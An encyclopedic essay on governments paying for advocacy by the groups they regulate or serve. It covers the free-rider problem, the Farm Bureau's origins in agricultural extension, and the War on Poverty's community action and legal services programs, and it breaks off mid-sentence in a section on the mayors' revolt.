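# Governments as patrons of advocacy for the groups they regulate or serve

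## What it means for a government to pay for advocacy

In public patronage of advocacy, a government pays for or otherwise sustains organizations that press it to change its policies. Advocacy means any effort to change public policy on behalf of a group or cause, including public campaigns, lawsuits and lobbying. Lobbying is advocacy through direct contact with lawmakers or officials about particular decisions. A patron is an outsider who pays to start or sustain an advocacy group whose members do not cover its costs. Patrons include foundations, trade unions, churches, rich individuals and governments. American officials were helping farmers to organize before the First World War, the federal government paid poor people to organize in the 1960s, and the European Union pays some of the running costs of groups that lobby it.

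It seems odd for a government to pay for advocacy, because a group with an office and paid staff will make demands, criticize officials and perhaps sue them. A government that wanted to avoid this conflict could keep its money. The reasons some people never organize without outside help partly explain why governments fund advocacy anyway.

### Why some interests need a patron

In 1951 the political scientist David Truman argued that interest groups arise more or less spontaneously. When an economic or political change hurts people, he said, they discover that they share the injury and form an association. The economist Mancur Olson disputed this in 1965, citing the free-rider problem. If a group wins cleaner air or a higher pension, everyone affected benefits, including those who never paid dues. Each person therefore does best by letting others pay, and if enough people reason this way,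 nobody pays.

Suppose a law would be worth $50 to each of 100,000 bus passengers, and a campaign for it would cost $500,000. If every passenger gave $5 and the campaign succeeded, each would get back ten times what she gave. But one passenger's $5 is only a hundred-thousandth of the budget. If it raises the chance of success by the same fraction, its expected return to her is a twentieth of a cent, so she keeps the $5. Suppose also that the law would cost five bus companies $1 million each, the same $5 million total that the passengers stand to gain. Any one company could pay for a $500,000 counter-campaign alone and, if it worked, come out $500,000 ahead. The passengers have what political scientists call a diffuse interest, one that many people share but in which each has too little at stake to pay for its defense. Some people give to causes out of conviction, expecting no return, but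 the arithmetic still explains why the companies will usually have a lobbyist and the passengers usually won't.

Olson saw two solutions to this problem. A group can offer its members something that outsiders cannot get, or it can make people join, as trade unions did where they had a closed shop. The joint American associations of retired teachers and retired persons offered medical insurance, tours and discounts, and so grew from about 750,000 members in 1965 to 13 million in 1979. Few groups could copy them. In *The Origins and Maintenance of Interest Groups in America*, the political scientist Jack Walker (1983) found that only about 15 percent of citizen groups, which are open to people of any occupation, offered insurance. Yet citizen groups had multiplied since 1960, which Walker attributed to their leaders finding patrons. A patron pays for the office and the first staff, so the group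 can begin without first collecting $5 from each of 100,000 strangers.

Walker surveyed national membership associations by mail in 1980 and 1981, leaving out unions and individual companies. Of the 913 groups surveyed, 564 sent usable replies. About 89 percent of the citizen groups had received outside money to get started, compared with 34 percent of groups whose members worked in profit-making trades.

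Governments were cautious patrons. Of the 210 groups that reported government support, 70 percent got public money only after they were running. Another 17 percent got start-up money from government and other patrons together, and 13 percent got it from government alone. Private individuals took more of the early risk. Governments also favored people who worked in public services over the diffuse interests of Olson's theory. Groups whose members worked mainly in government or nonprofit bodies got an average of 15 percent of their revenue from government, compared with 9 percent for citizen groups.

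Walker concluded that most groups formed in the upheavals of the 1960s arose "at the bidding of the patrons themselves". More than half of the 46 groups for older people in the survey dated from after 1965, the year in which Congress passed Medicare and the Older Americans Act, so the groups were in part a result of the laws. Anthony Nownes and Grant Neeley, who later surveyed the founders of groups, rejected the strong form of this thesis. Walker's conclusion also calls for caution because his questionnaire could reach only groups that still existed in 1980, and so missed those that had failed, with or without a patron. A more modest claim still holds, that outside money keeps many groups going and that some interests need it far more than others. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2021), in *Resources and Agendas*, point out that this makes representation unequal from the start, because the ways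 an interest can organize depend on what kind of interest it is. Groups that live on patronage are also more likely to use "outside" strategies, which work through public pressure, than to rely on quiet contact with officials.

### The forms that public money takes

An operating grant, which many funders call core funding, is public money for a group's general running costs, such as rent, salaries and accounting. It gives the group the most freedom because the money isn't tied to work agreed in advance. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work with agreed outputs, such as a training course or a report. The funder has more control, and the group must cover much of its running costs from other sources.

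A legislature can also create advocacy inside the government. It may legally require a public agency to advocate for the people it serves, as American law does with the local agencies that plan services for older people. The advocate is then a public employee, who has job security but also answers to superiors. The legislature may also reserve seats on a program's governing board for people the program serves. This may take little money, but the people in those seats get information, staff help and a vote, all of which would cost an outside group a lot.

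With a compulsory levy, the state requires everyone in a trade or workforce to pay toward a body that represents them, so it contributes its power to collect rather than its own revenue. This form of support addresses Olson's free-rider problem most directly, because it makes free riding illegal.

Some government support for advocacy groups doesn't appear in grant budgets. Walker lists reduced postal rates for nonprofit mailings, tax rules, and payments from regulatory agencies to groups that want to testify at their hearings. He also noticed that many public employees charge their association dues and conference travel to the agencies they work for, so taxpayers cover an unknown share of what these associations record as members' dues.

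A government acting as a patron pays partly for a group's advocacy, or for its survival as a representative of somebody. An ordinary service contract pays only for the service. A city that hires a charity to deliver 10,000 meals would lose nothing if the charity never spoke about food policy, and it could hire a caterer the next year. The distinction is less clear in practice. A meals contract may cover half the salary of a director who spends the other half of the week lobbying for a larger meals budget, and the contract makes that lobbying possible even though nobody intended it to.

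### What the government gets

A government consists of many offices, and the one that pays for advocacy is often not the one being pressured. This makes it much less odd for a government to fund groups that lobby it. A bureau may be glad to see a delegation from a group it funds arrive at the legislature on the day of the bureau's budget hearing.

Six motives recur in the history of public patronage. The most obvious is the need for information. Officials in a capital often do not know how a program works three hundred miles away, or whom it has missed, and an organized group can tell them. A second is legitimacy, because a decision is easier to defend when the people it affects have had a recognized part in making it.

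Support for an agency's budget is the motive officials are least likely to put in writing. Walker said bluntly that agencies organize their constituents partly so that they will lobby Congress and the president for the agencies. In *Renegotiating or Abandoning a Social Contract*, the agricultural economist George McDowell used the farm-education service run by American universities to work out what this requires. The service must leave its clients better off, and they must give the agency the credit. The agency must be able to find them again to ask for help, which is easy with farmers and hard with museum visitors. Finally, the benefits clients have had and still expect must outweigh the burden of speaking up. Agencies can reduce that burden, as the farm-education service did by organizing trips to Washington for its volunteers.

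Groups also help governments run programs. When a federal law works through fifty states and thousands of local bodies, somebody has to spread good practice and draft model bills, and an association of the people who do the work can take on much of this. Governments may also fund groups to balance stronger lobbies. A ministry that hears every week from the bus companies may want to hear from passengers too, either out of fairness or because it wants allies against the companies. The sixth motive is social peace. Walker found that foundation officials in the 1960s believed the political system would stay stable only if the anger then spilling into protest and violence could be expressed through legitimate organizations, and governments have reasoned the same way.

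These motives usually occur together, and most of them give officials a reason to pick a group that already agrees with their agency. Among groups with government money in Walker's survey, 46 percent wanted more public services or regulation and 23 percent wanted less. Among groups without it, 21 percent wanted more and 62 percent wanted less. Walker took the gap as a sign that agencies rarely sponsor groups that do not share their sympathies. A survey taken at one moment cannot rule out that groups come to favor the government because it funds them, though the gap did persist when he compared groups within the same sector.

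### Benefits and controls

Public money usually comes with conditions. The political scientists Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier studied these conditions for labor unions in Latin America, where states commonly recognized, subsidized and supervised a limited set of organizations, an arrangement known as corporatism. *Inducements versus Constraints* (Collier and Collier 2014) divides that arrangement into two parts. Inducements are the benefits a state gives an organization: official recognition, a monopoly on representing its constituency, compulsory membership and subsidies. Constraints are the controls it attaches, such as limits on strikes and on what the organization may demand, rules about who may lead it, and powers to inspect its books or intervene in its affairs. They scored the labor laws of twenty countries on both scales for every year from 1901 to 1975.

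Inducements and constraints varied separately, and the mix tended to depend on how much a government needed the unions. Where rulers wanted labor's political support, or faced unions that were already strong, the law offered many inducements and fewer constraints. Where they wanted tame unions but had little need of their votes, as in Brazil under Getúlio Vargas, both were high. Governments that wanted control and did not mind labor's hatred relied on constraints alone. The bargain is clearest in Argentina, where unions widely opposed a 1943 law that imposed heavy controls. Two years later Juan Perón, who needed the unions' support in his pursuit of the presidency, offered a law with similar controls and far more benefits, and they accepted it. Collier and Collier concede that law on paper can differ a good deal from law in practice, but a labor law is a fair guide to what a government wanted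 when it passed or rewrote it.

An inducement can control people as effectively as a constraint. A state can recognize a friendly union that meets its formal conditions and refuse to recognize a radical one. Once a union's income and standing come from officials, its leaders have less reason to listen to members. Political scientists call this co-optation, which means softening a critic by giving it money, a seat or a role. When Chile legalized unions in 1924, with a subsidy drawn from profit-sharing, the unions understood this danger but disagreed about whether to accept it. The Marxists disliked the controls but took the deal because they thought they could use the capitalist state's laws to fight capitalism, while the anarchists rejected it entirely.

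### County agents and the Farm Bureau

In an early American case of public patronage, the controls came late and applied mostly to the government's own staff. In 1911 the chamber of commerce of Broome County, New York, set up a "bureau" to organize field demonstrations for farmers. Living History Farm's *Ag Lobbies Washington* traces the Farm Bureau to this office. In 1914 Congress passed the Smith-Lever Act, which offered the states grants for agricultural extension, meaning practical teaching for people who would never enroll at a college. The federal government matched state money fifty-fifty, according to *The Farm Bureau*, an Iowa history, and the land-grant colleges, the public institutions that taught agriculture, supervised the work. The central figure was the county agent, who lived among the farmers and whose salary came at least partly from public funds.

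The agent needed a local body to work with. In 1917, officials at the Department of Agriculture set out to standardize the county associations that had grown up around the agents. Alfred True, who ran the federal side of the program until 1923, describes this effort in his official history, *A History of Agricultural Extension Work in the United States, 1785-1923* (1928). The officials thought of the farm bureau as a "quasi-public body", part of the extension organization, with committees on dairying or livestock that would help plan the county's program. They wrote model constitutions for the county bureaus, for state federations, and for a national federation, two years before one existed. Wartime food campaigns sped up the work. The share of agricultural counties with an agent rose from a little over 30 percent when the Smith-Lever Act took effect to more than 75 percent by the middle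 of 1919.

Farm bureaus, which charged dues, also paid part of the agent's costs. As their share rose after the war, many of their officers came to think of him as their "hired man". The government had supplied a full-time organizer with a reason to visit every farm, which is what a scattered membership finds hardest to buy for itself. Once he had signed up members, their dues could help pay for him.

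The bureaus' early politics served their patrons' interest in larger budgets. They worked for state laws that favored extension and for generous federal appropriations to pay for it. They later took up other issues. When county bureaus in Illinois formed a state association in 1916, its constitution committed it to using its influence for wise legislation and against unwise legislation, and by June of that year its main business was bills on grain inspection, seeds and tax collection. In November 1919 about 500 delegates and visitors met in Chicago to found a national body. Those from the East, South and West mostly wanted an educational association of the kind the department had designed. Those from the Middle West, who were far more numerous, wanted a business organization. They compromised by forming the American Farm Bureau Federation, which decided in March 1920 to open a legislative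 office in Washington. By late 1921 it had 967,279 members in 1,486 county bureaus, and its program covered tariffs, taxes, railways, banking and farm credit.

In a New Year's message for 1921, the federation's president, James Howard, told county agents, who were public employees, that they were "the keystone of the federation" and that a weak county bureau was the sign of a weak agent. Federal officials wrote similar things that winter, and one described the farm bureau as "practically a public institution". Rival farm organizations and merchants complained to Congress that taxpayers were building up one private lobby at the expense of others. A House committee held hearings in 1921 but issued no report.

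True and Howard tried to settle the matter in a memorandum they signed in April 1921. Agents were to serve all farmers, members or not, and could no longer run membership drives, collect dues, edit the bureaus' publications or manage their business. They could still "aid the farming people" in forming farm bureaus but could not organize the bureaus themselves, a distinction that was probably hard to apply in practice. In August 1922 Secretary of Agriculture Henry C. Wallace repeated the main prohibitions and called the agents public teachers. In Collier and Collier's terms, the Farm Bureau had received inducements in the form of recognition, a publicly paid organizer and, in some states, appropriations, while the constraints applied to the agents. The memorandum did not limit what the federation could ask of Congress.

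The Farm Bureau asked for a great deal, including a role in the Department of Agriculture's own programs. In an oral history, Illinois State Museum's *Charles Shuman*, the farm leader Charles Shuman recalled that after the Supreme Court struck down the main New Deal farm law in 1936, the Bureau was "very instrumental" in drafting its replacement, which drew its money from the Treasury. Shuman also remembered the Bureau and the extension service growing apart as the Bureau lobbied more. They officially separated in 1954, forty years after the Smith-Lever Act. William Block's *The separation of the Farm Bureau and the Extension Service* (1960) covers the dispute over the separation in 304 pages.

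The best-known judgment on the episode is Grant McConnell's *The Decline of Agrarian Democracy* (2023), first published in 1953. The Populists of the late nineteenth century had protested on behalf of all common people. By the middle of the twentieth, a centralized structure of power, with the Farm Bureau as a leading example, had replaced that broad movement, and McConnell saw this as a loss. On this view, public patronage organized the wrong farmers, or too few of them.

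True's record supports part of this and complicates the rest. Members paid dues, and the federation they built departed from the department's design at the founding meeting, so it is hard to see it as a lobby that officials created to suit themselves. But the dues were $10 in 27 states, which would have kept poorer farmers out, and only four Southern states had any considerable number of county bureaus. Race is also part of the explanation, because in much of the country it determined which farmers public programs were built to serve, and this did not begin with the Farm Bureau.

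McDowell, writing from inside the extension system half a century after McConnell, thought the arrangement had harmed the patron more than the public. Extension had cultivated farm groups for their political support and become, in his word, "hostage" to them. In 1967 Virginia Tech, the state's land-grant university, tried to widen extension into a service for every citizen. Some years later, the Virginia Farm Bureau and its allies visited the university's incoming president, James McComas, in Ohio. They told him that if he wanted the agricultural community's support for anything, he would have to put extension back under the College of Agriculture. He did so in 1989. By then, farming people were about 2 percent of the American population, and agricultural programs took about 40 percent of extension's resources nationwide.

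McDowell had a stake in the question, as a reformer who wanted extension to serve more people, and his evidence comes from one state, Virginia. But his four conditions do predict the outcome. An agency that needs political support at budget time will look for clients who are easy to find, know whom to thank and have the means to speak up. People who are poor or unorganized usually don't fit that description, and McDowell expected public service to go first to the well connected unless someone powerful took up the others' cause.

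## How the War on Poverty paid poor people to organize, 1961–1967

In the early 1960s, the Ford Foundation and a committee under President John F. Kennedy paid for experiments to help poor people in a few American cities. Congress turned the experiments into a national program in 1964. Within about three years, the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO), the new agency that ran President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, was financing more than 1,000 community action agencies. These local public or nonprofit bodies planned and ran antipoverty work, and federal law required poor people to take part in running them. This approach grew out of ideas about juvenile crime.

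### A theory of delinquency

In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower asked Congress for $5 million a year to help the states fight delinquency, which officials then treated much like a sickness in the child. The sociologists Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin disagreed. In *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960) they argued that slum children want the same things as other children, but schools and employers give them few lawful ways to get them. Unable to settle for less, some try unlawful ways out of frustration. Counseling one gang would not stop the next from forming, they argued, because the neighborhood would keep producing the same frustration. They concluded that the main effort should go into "the reorganization of slum communities". Saul Alinsky, a Chicago organizer who taught poor neighborhoods to confront landlords and officials, had told senators much the same in 1956.

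A project to test the theory already existed. In 1958 the Henry Street Settlement, a New York charity, asked Columbia University's school of social work to help it design a program against delinquency. Cloward and Ohlin devised one, and the settlement and other neighborhood groups formed Mobilization for Youth to run it. The National Institute of Mental Health gave the new organization a two-year planning grant.

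In May 1961 Kennedy created the President's Committee on Juvenile Delinquency and Youth Crime, with his brother Robert, the attorney general, as chairman. David Hackett, who ran its staff, found that the professionals could not agree, so he picked Ohlin and relied on his judgment, according to the Office of Economic Opportunity (OEO)'s 1968 administrative history. The committee gave Mobilization for Youth money to start work and gave other cities planning grants. There were nineteen of these cities according to Hackett's oral history (1980) and sixteen according to the OEO history. To qualify, a city had to unite its public and private agencies behind one plan.

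That condition required agencies to cooperate with one another, which is different from helping poor people make demands on them. Sanford Kravitz, who coordinated the committee's programs, recalled that the staff hoped to reform schools, welfare agencies and employment offices with a mixture of expert understanding, political clout and new money. Some of the grants failed outright, but Kravitz thought the experience exposed several problems, including that cities had almost entirely excluded residents from planning programs meant for them.

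Meanwhile, the Ford Foundation was funding "gray areas" programs, named for the declining districts of big cities. Most of its 1962 grants went to new corporations set up to coordinate a city's agencies. The one in New Haven had a nine-man board, with members from the mayor's office, the redevelopment agency, the school board, the charities, a citizens' group and Yale. Paul Ylvisaker, who ran the program, listed among its inventions techniques borrowed from agricultural extension, the service whose county agents had built up the Farm Bureau. OEO's historians later found that Ylvisaker's concept already contained almost everything in community action except a rule that poor people take part.

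### Drafting the participation clause

In October 1963 Kennedy gave Walter Heller, his chief economic adviser, permission to assemble proposals for an attack on poverty. Heller's staff gathered 58 ideas, mostly from two departments. The day after Kennedy's assassination, Johnson told Heller to go full speed ahead, but the proposals did not form a coherent program. Hackett and his colleague Richard Boone, who knew the gray areas work well, offered Heller and the Budget Bureau an approach that could unify the ideas. William Cannon of the bureau suggested trying it in ten places, with a "development corporation" in each. James Sundquist, an Agriculture Department official who worked on the plans, later wrote that in a single week in December aid to community organizations went from an incidental weapon to "the entire arsenal".

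The bill took shape quickly. Norbert Schlei, who led the drafting, recalled in an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1980) that he began writing the statute while the thinking was still at an early stage, because it was time to get something on paper. Boone worried that organizations might agree on a local plan among themselves and leave the poor out. At a meeting on February 4, 1964, he used the phrase "maximum feasible participation" so often that Adam Yarmolinsky, a Defense Department official on the task force, remarked on it. When Boone asked how many more times he would have to say it before it became part of the program, Yarmolinsky told him a couple more.

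Harold Horowitz, a government lawyer, wrote Boone's phrase into the bill. A draft of February 19 had called for representatives of "community and neighborhood groups" on each local agency's governing body. A new draft five days later included the phrase, and the Act that Congress passed in August kept it but had no rule about seats on the governing bodies.

The drafters gave different accounts of what they had meant. Horowitz remembered Kravitz calling the clause a 25-year leap in the structure of public programs. Kravitz himself wrote that much of the discussion had been about creating jobs for poor people as aides to professionals. He said the planners also wanted residents on neighborhood advisory boards but never discussed whether residents would control an agency. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked on the task force and became the program's best-known critic, thought the clause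 was meant to ensure that people shut out of politics, above all Black southerners, got their share of the benefits. Yarmolinsky admitted that he and his colleagues had largely overlooked the power of the poor, even in a city as sensitive to power as Washington.

Congress gave the clause even less thought. In 1966, Representative Sam Gibbons of Florida went back through the 1964 testimony to find out what the administration had intended. He found that Sargent Shriver, who became OEO's first director, had never mentioned the words, and that only Robert Kennedy had discussed them, in a couple of lines. Some people told Gibbons the clause was revolutionary, while others took it as a friendly way of saying that the programs should hire poor people where they could.

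Most of these recollections date from 1966 or later, when the clause had already caused a public fight and its drafters had reasons to exaggerate or downplay their intentions. But they agree that nobody decided beforehand whether poor people would advise the new agencies or govern them, and the near silence in the hearings supports this. David Grossman, a former OEO official, thought the civil rights movement did much to settle the question. Black Americans were reading the phrase at a time when the movement was already demanding a say in decisions, and the law gave them a place to make that demand.

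### How the money reached a neighborhood

Under the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, a community action program had to mobilize a community's resources against poverty and offer services on a large enough scale to promise progress. A public or private nonprofit agency, other than a political party, had to run or coordinate it. The program also had to have the "maximum feasible participation" of local residents and the people it was meant to help.

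Extension money had gone to farmers through the states and their colleges, but OEO could pay a local agency directly, even one that the mayor disliked. A formula divided most of the money among the states according to their numbers of welfare recipients, unemployed people and children in very poor families, but the state governments did not distribute it. OEO's director could pay an agency to plan a program and then pay up to 90 percent of the cost of running it, at least until the middle of 1966. The local share could be space, equipment or services, which suited people who had no money to contribute. For a $100,000 program, OEO could pay $90,000 while a church lent rooms worth the other $10,000.

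A governor had thirty days to veto a grant, but governors seldom did. In September 1967 OEO counted 28 vetoes in 21,000 grants. Congress exempted grants to existing colleges and universities from the veto, which later mattered in Mississippi.

The Act did not define the boards, so OEO's guide of February 1965 asked that they include elected officials, leaders of private organizations, and people from the areas and groups that the program served. A later workbook ruled out tokenism and required that poor people and their advocates hold "positions of evident influence". OEO officials sometimes used one-third as a working figure for the poor's share of board members, but Shriver refused to commit to it, and Congress did not write it into law until 1966.

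OEO enforced its rules unevenly but sometimes strictly. Its inspection office, under the former journalist William Haddad, telephoned people on proposed boards to check whether they were really poor. Shriver relied so heavily on the office's reports that they amounted to a veto on early grants, which Jack Conway, who ran the community action program, resented. Philadelphia's mayor, James Tate, named a task force of thirteen people, eleven of them city officials, and asked for $13 million. OEO told him that officials could fill no more than a third of the seats. The resulting board had five mayoral appointees, a judge, twelve representatives of churches, unions, racial groups and charities, and twelve representatives of the poor. In Franklin County, Illinois, OEO spent $155,000 and then shut the local agency down, partly because its board had ignored the poorest part of the area. Shriver said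 that by late 1966 nine boards in ten had members from the areas they served, and that these members held an average of 30 percent of the seats on those boards.

Much of an agency's contact with poor people took place at neighborhood centers. A center put several services under one roof, within reach of people who rarely went downtown. The one in Waterloo, Iowa, housed the activities of 17 agencies. About 700 centers were open by mid-1967, and OEO estimated that four million people had used them for health care, legal aid or other help.

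Agencies also hired the people they served. During the 1967 fiscal year they employed about 85,000 poor people in what OEO called subprofessional jobs, such as teacher's aide or community worker. In South Barelas, a Spanish-speaking community outside Albuquerque, the agency hired a local man as an employment counselor, and in three months he placed 197 people in temporary or permanent jobs. A community worker had a salary and a reason to visit every household, so she could do for a poor neighborhood some of what the county agent had done for farmers. Depending on who supervised her, she used those visits to organize her neighbors or to tell them about a clinic.

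In most places the program probably paid for services, such as clinics, more than for organizing. John Wofford, a deputy director of the program, described most local proposals as separate service projects put together in one binder. Much of the money, he said, went to bodies such as school systems that already knew how to spend it. In fiscal 1967 Congress set aside $352 million for Head Start, OEO's preschool program, and left communities $323 million to spend as they chose in all other fields. Some of the spending produced neither services nor organization. Two years after East Boston's agency opened, an internal squabble had left it with four aides who were unsure what they were supposed to do.

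### Elections with few voters

Some agencies asked existing neighborhood groups to name representatives of the poor, some let officials appoint them, and several large cities held special elections. Critics later quoted very low turnout figures for eligible residents: 0.7 percent in Los Angeles, 2.4 percent in Boston, 2.7 percent in Philadelphia, 4.2 percent in Cleveland and 5 percent in Kansas City, Missouri.

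Mancur Olson's argument about free riders partly explains the low turnout. A voter had to find an unfamiliar polling place and choose among people she had probably never heard of, for a seat on a board with uncertain powers, and the whole neighborhood would share whatever the winner achieved. These elections also had no parties to get people to the polls. The low turnout weakens any claim that the winners had a mandate, since a candidate with a large family or the backing of one church could win. But the usual alternative, someone picked by an official, had no obviously better claim to the seat. A member elected by a handful of votes could still demand to see the budget, and the board had to let her speak.

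### Chicago: the mayor's committee

Mayor Richard Daley of Chicago ran the strongest Democratic Party organization in any American city and did not intend to share control of the program. In April 1964 he told a House committee that he would be satisfied if the new money followed the procedures of existing projects in his city, which meant his administration would control it. Representative Peter Frelinghuysen objected that the bill would not do this. "As far as we are concerned, Congressman, that is what it does," Daley replied. The following month Yarmolinsky assured one of Daley's aides that Washington firmly intended to work only through the mayor's committee, and would bypass city halls only where a community had no coordinated effort.

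OEO made its grants to the Chicago Committee on Urban Opportunity, under two citywide committees whose members Daley appointed. As elsewhere, the money paid for neighborhood centers and jobs for poor residents. But city hall controlled the appointments and could influence the hiring, which made the program a new source of patronage for a party organization that depended on public jobs. People who owed their positions to the mayor were unlikely to organize pickets against him.

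The Woodlawn Organization, a neighborhood group on the South Side that Alinsky had helped to found, wanted a program it could influence. In 1965 it published an eleven-page "black paper" that called the antipoverty effort a "war against the poor" and accused rich whites of making decisions for Black people with the help of handpicked Black subordinates. OEO left Daley in control of the main program, but in 1967 it gave the Woodlawn group a direct grant of about $927,000 to train members of two street gangs for jobs, with gang leaders on the payroll. City hall and the police were hostile to the project, a Senate subcommittee investigated it, and it ended in 1968. The mayor's committee, which had most of the money and was not in conflict with city hall, continued.

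### Syracuse: training people to protest

OEO tried nearly the opposite in Syracuse, New York. Early in 1965 it gave Syracuse University about $314,000 for a center that would train organizers and send them into poor neighborhoods to practice. The city's antipoverty agency had no control over the money. The center brought in Alinsky as a part-time consultant, although he despised the War on Poverty and published an article about it that year titled "Political Pornography".

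Alinsky's method began with a grievance people already had, such as a broken boiler or a rude caseworker. An organizer went door to door to find it, brought together the people who shared it, and helped them confront whoever had the power to fix it. A small victory persuaded them that the next meeting was worth attending. In Syracuse the trainees registered poor people to vote and organized public housing tenants, who took their complaints to the housing authority.

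Here the federal government was paying mostly for protest against public officials, with few services attached. William Walsh, the Republican mayor, was running for reelection that autumn and saw the registration drive as an effort to defeat him, but he won. Late in the year, less than a year after the federal experiment began, OEO declined to renew the center's direct grant and told the organizers to seek money through the city's antipoverty agency, where the people they had been confronting had a say. Tenants traveled to Washington to protest, without success.

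Alinsky's neighborhood organizations usually raised money locally, mainly from churches, before he would begin. The Syracuse tenants had not had time to build up local funding. The grant paid for an organizer, but it left the tenants dependent on a patron that also needed the goodwill of mayors.

### Mississippi: preschools and a movement

The Child Development Group of Mississippi (CDGM) also used federal money to organize poor people, but did so by running preschools. It began in the summer of 1965 with a Head Start grant of about $1.5 million. Many of its staff came from the civil rights movement, and it shared its base at Mount Beulah with the headquarters of the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, which was challenging the state's white Democrats.

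Mississippi's segregationist governor could have vetoed a direct grant. OEO instead made the grant through Mary Holmes Junior College, a very small, mostly Black college. William Phillips, who handled OEO's relations with Congress, attributed this to "various legal and political considerations" in an interview for the LBJ Presidential Library (1980). The most important legal consideration was the 1964 Act's exemption of colleges from the governor's veto.

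The money paid for meals, medical checks, teaching, and wages for Black parents and neighbors who worked in the centers. In much of rural Mississippi, white landowners and employers controlled Black families' livelihoods and could take them away if a family tried to vote or joined a protest. They did not control Head Start salaries. Local committees ran the centers, so people whom the state had kept off juries and voting rolls now hired staff and kept accounts.

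Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, a member of the Senate Appropriations Committee, pressed OEO to cut CDGM off, and the committee's investigators made the group one of their main targets. CDGM waited months for its next grant. Busloads of teachers and small children then went to Washington with toys and art supplies to lobby Congress. OEO afterwards gave CDGM half of what it had asked for, partly in response to the demonstration, according to the Brown-Tougaloo Exchange's *Freedom Now!* The second grant, early in 1966, was about $5.6 million.

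The lobbying had won CDGM some money, but Stennis, who had a say in OEO's budget, kept pressing Shriver to cut off the group's funding. On August 25, 1966, the Child Development Group of Mississippi (1966) applied for another $20.3 million, enough for 13,500 children at 170 centers in 37 counties. Its existing program reached only 7 percent of the state's eligible children. That same month OEO quietly helped set up a more moderate rival, Mississippi Action for Progress, and Shriver then announced that the rival would replace CDGM.

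An Office of Economic Opportunity report on supplemental appropriations (1966) justified the decision by citing discrepancies in CDGM's finances and operating procedures, and raised the possibility of new funding if the group changed how it worked. CDGM answered the accusations one by one. In a memo held by the National Museum of African American History and Culture, it traced an alleged discrepancy of $500,000 to a clerical error of $15,000. It is hard to judge every disputed item from the charges and replies, and CDGM, which had grown very fast with inexperienced staff, may well have kept poor records. But OEO had prepared a replacement before it announced its findings, which suggests that it had concerns beyond bookkeeping.

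The group had gained allies by then. The Citizens' Crusade Against Poverty, a coalition backed by trade-union money and directed by Richard Boone, who had left OEO, led the protest. A newspaper advertisement headlined "Say it ain't so, Sarge" carried more than a hundred signatures, including that of Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers. In December 1966 OEO relented and awarded the group $7.9 million for twelve months. According to the Presbyterian Historical Society's *Head Start and Civil Rights*, the grant came after a national Presbyterian board agreed to cover any spending that government auditors disallowed, which greatly weakened Stennis's charges.

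CDGM had in effect found a second patron to guarantee it to the first. Even so, it lasted only a little more than a year longer, dissolving in January 1968. When Head Start marked its twenty-fifth anniversary in Mississippi, 21 of the state's programs traced their existence to CDGM, according to a program note in Maestra Productions' *CDGM Panel at Tougaloo Chapel 2015*. Officials could stop funding the statewide organization more easily than they could take preschools away from the parents who used them.

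### Lawyers for the poor

The War on Poverty also paid for legal advocacy, which did not require a large membership. One tenant with a lawyer can challenge a rule that affects every tenant in the city, and if she wins, the others benefit without taking part.

Charities had offered legal aid for decades, mostly from downtown offices that many poor people never visited. In a July 1964 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, the married lawyers Edgar and Jean Cahn proposed a more combative model, in which neighborhood law firms with ties to universities would press officials, charities and local businesses to answer residents' grievances. Edgar Cahn, who had been working for Robert Kennedy at the Justice Department, told an interviewer for the LBJ Presidential Library (1980) that he was at first forbidden to publish the article because it might look like an attack by Kennedy on Johnson, although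 copies were already circulating in Washington.

The 1964 Act did not mention lawyers, but the Cahns persuaded Shriver that it allowed OEO to pay for them, and he hired Jean Cahn to plan a program. Many lawyers feared that free offices would take paying clients, that nonlawyers would direct their work, and that the government was moving toward socializing the profession. The National Legal Aid and Defender Association argued in December 1964 that existing legal aid bodies could do the job. Jean Cahn spent much of her time winning over the American Bar Association, and in February 1965 its delegates endorsed the program without a dissenting vote. Lewis Powell, the association's president and later a Supreme Court justice, helped get the resolution passed.

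The bar's conditions were that it have a part in making policy and that nonlawyers not control the work. The second was awkward because the law governing the program required the participation of the poor. Clinton Bamberger, the first director of legal services, and his deputy Earl Johnson wrote guidelines that required local programs to put poor people on their boards and encouraged them to form councils of clients. *1965-1975*, a history of federal legal aid, calls this perhaps the most controversial part of the guidelines, and OEO had to monitor local programs constantly to make sure they complied. Poor board members could help decide whether an office put evictions or consumer fraud first, but the lawyers still conducted the cases.

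Under the guidelines, groups of poor people could become clients, and lawyers were to seek changes in statutes, regulations and administrative practice as well as handle individual disputes. The guidelines barred most criminal work and any case that could earn a private lawyer a fee. Bamberger chose to pay salaried lawyers at nonprofit offices rather than reimburse private lawyers case by case. He thought a national system of reimbursement would cost too much and would not produce aggressive advocates. A lawyer with a private practice might also hesitate to sue the city or a business that could become a client.

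Funding for legal services started at about $25 million in 1966. In 1967 Johnson, by then the director, made "law reform" the program's chief goal, because the offices could never meet the demand from individual clients and one successful test case might help thousands of people. By 1968 there were 260 programs, in every state but North Dakota, where the governor had vetoed the grants. The political scientist Susan Lawrence later counted 119 Supreme Court cases that legal services lawyers brought between 1966 and 1974, of which they won 62 percent. In *King v. Smith* (1968) they persuaded the Court to strike down an Alabama rule that cut off welfare to children if their mother had a relationship with a man. In such cases the federal government was often paying for lawsuits against state or local governments.

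Community action agencies were often uneasy about these lawyers. The Act let each agency choose its own antipoverty programs, and few chose legal services. Some agencies were part of the local governments that the lawyers might sue, while others wanted the money for their own programs or wanted control over the cases. Shriver therefore set aside OEO money for legal services, and local agencies could not divert it.

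## The mayors' revolt and what became of community action, 1965–2026

By the middle of 1965 several big-city mayors, most of them Democrats, were complaining to a Democratic president that his antipoverty program paid people to oppose them. They had some grounds. Besides the trainees in Syracuse, staff at some local agencies led welfare applicants to picket or sit in at welfare offices until they were served, and agencies in several cities helped stop urban renewal projects. City of Rockford's *A History of Community Action*, which tells the story from the agencies' side, counts these as achievements. Mayors answered to voters for the welfare offices and renewal plans but had no say over the grants that paid for the pickets. James Gaither, a Johnson White House aide, told an interviewer for the LBJ Library (1980) that the mayors were "always complaining" because the programs were outside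 their control.

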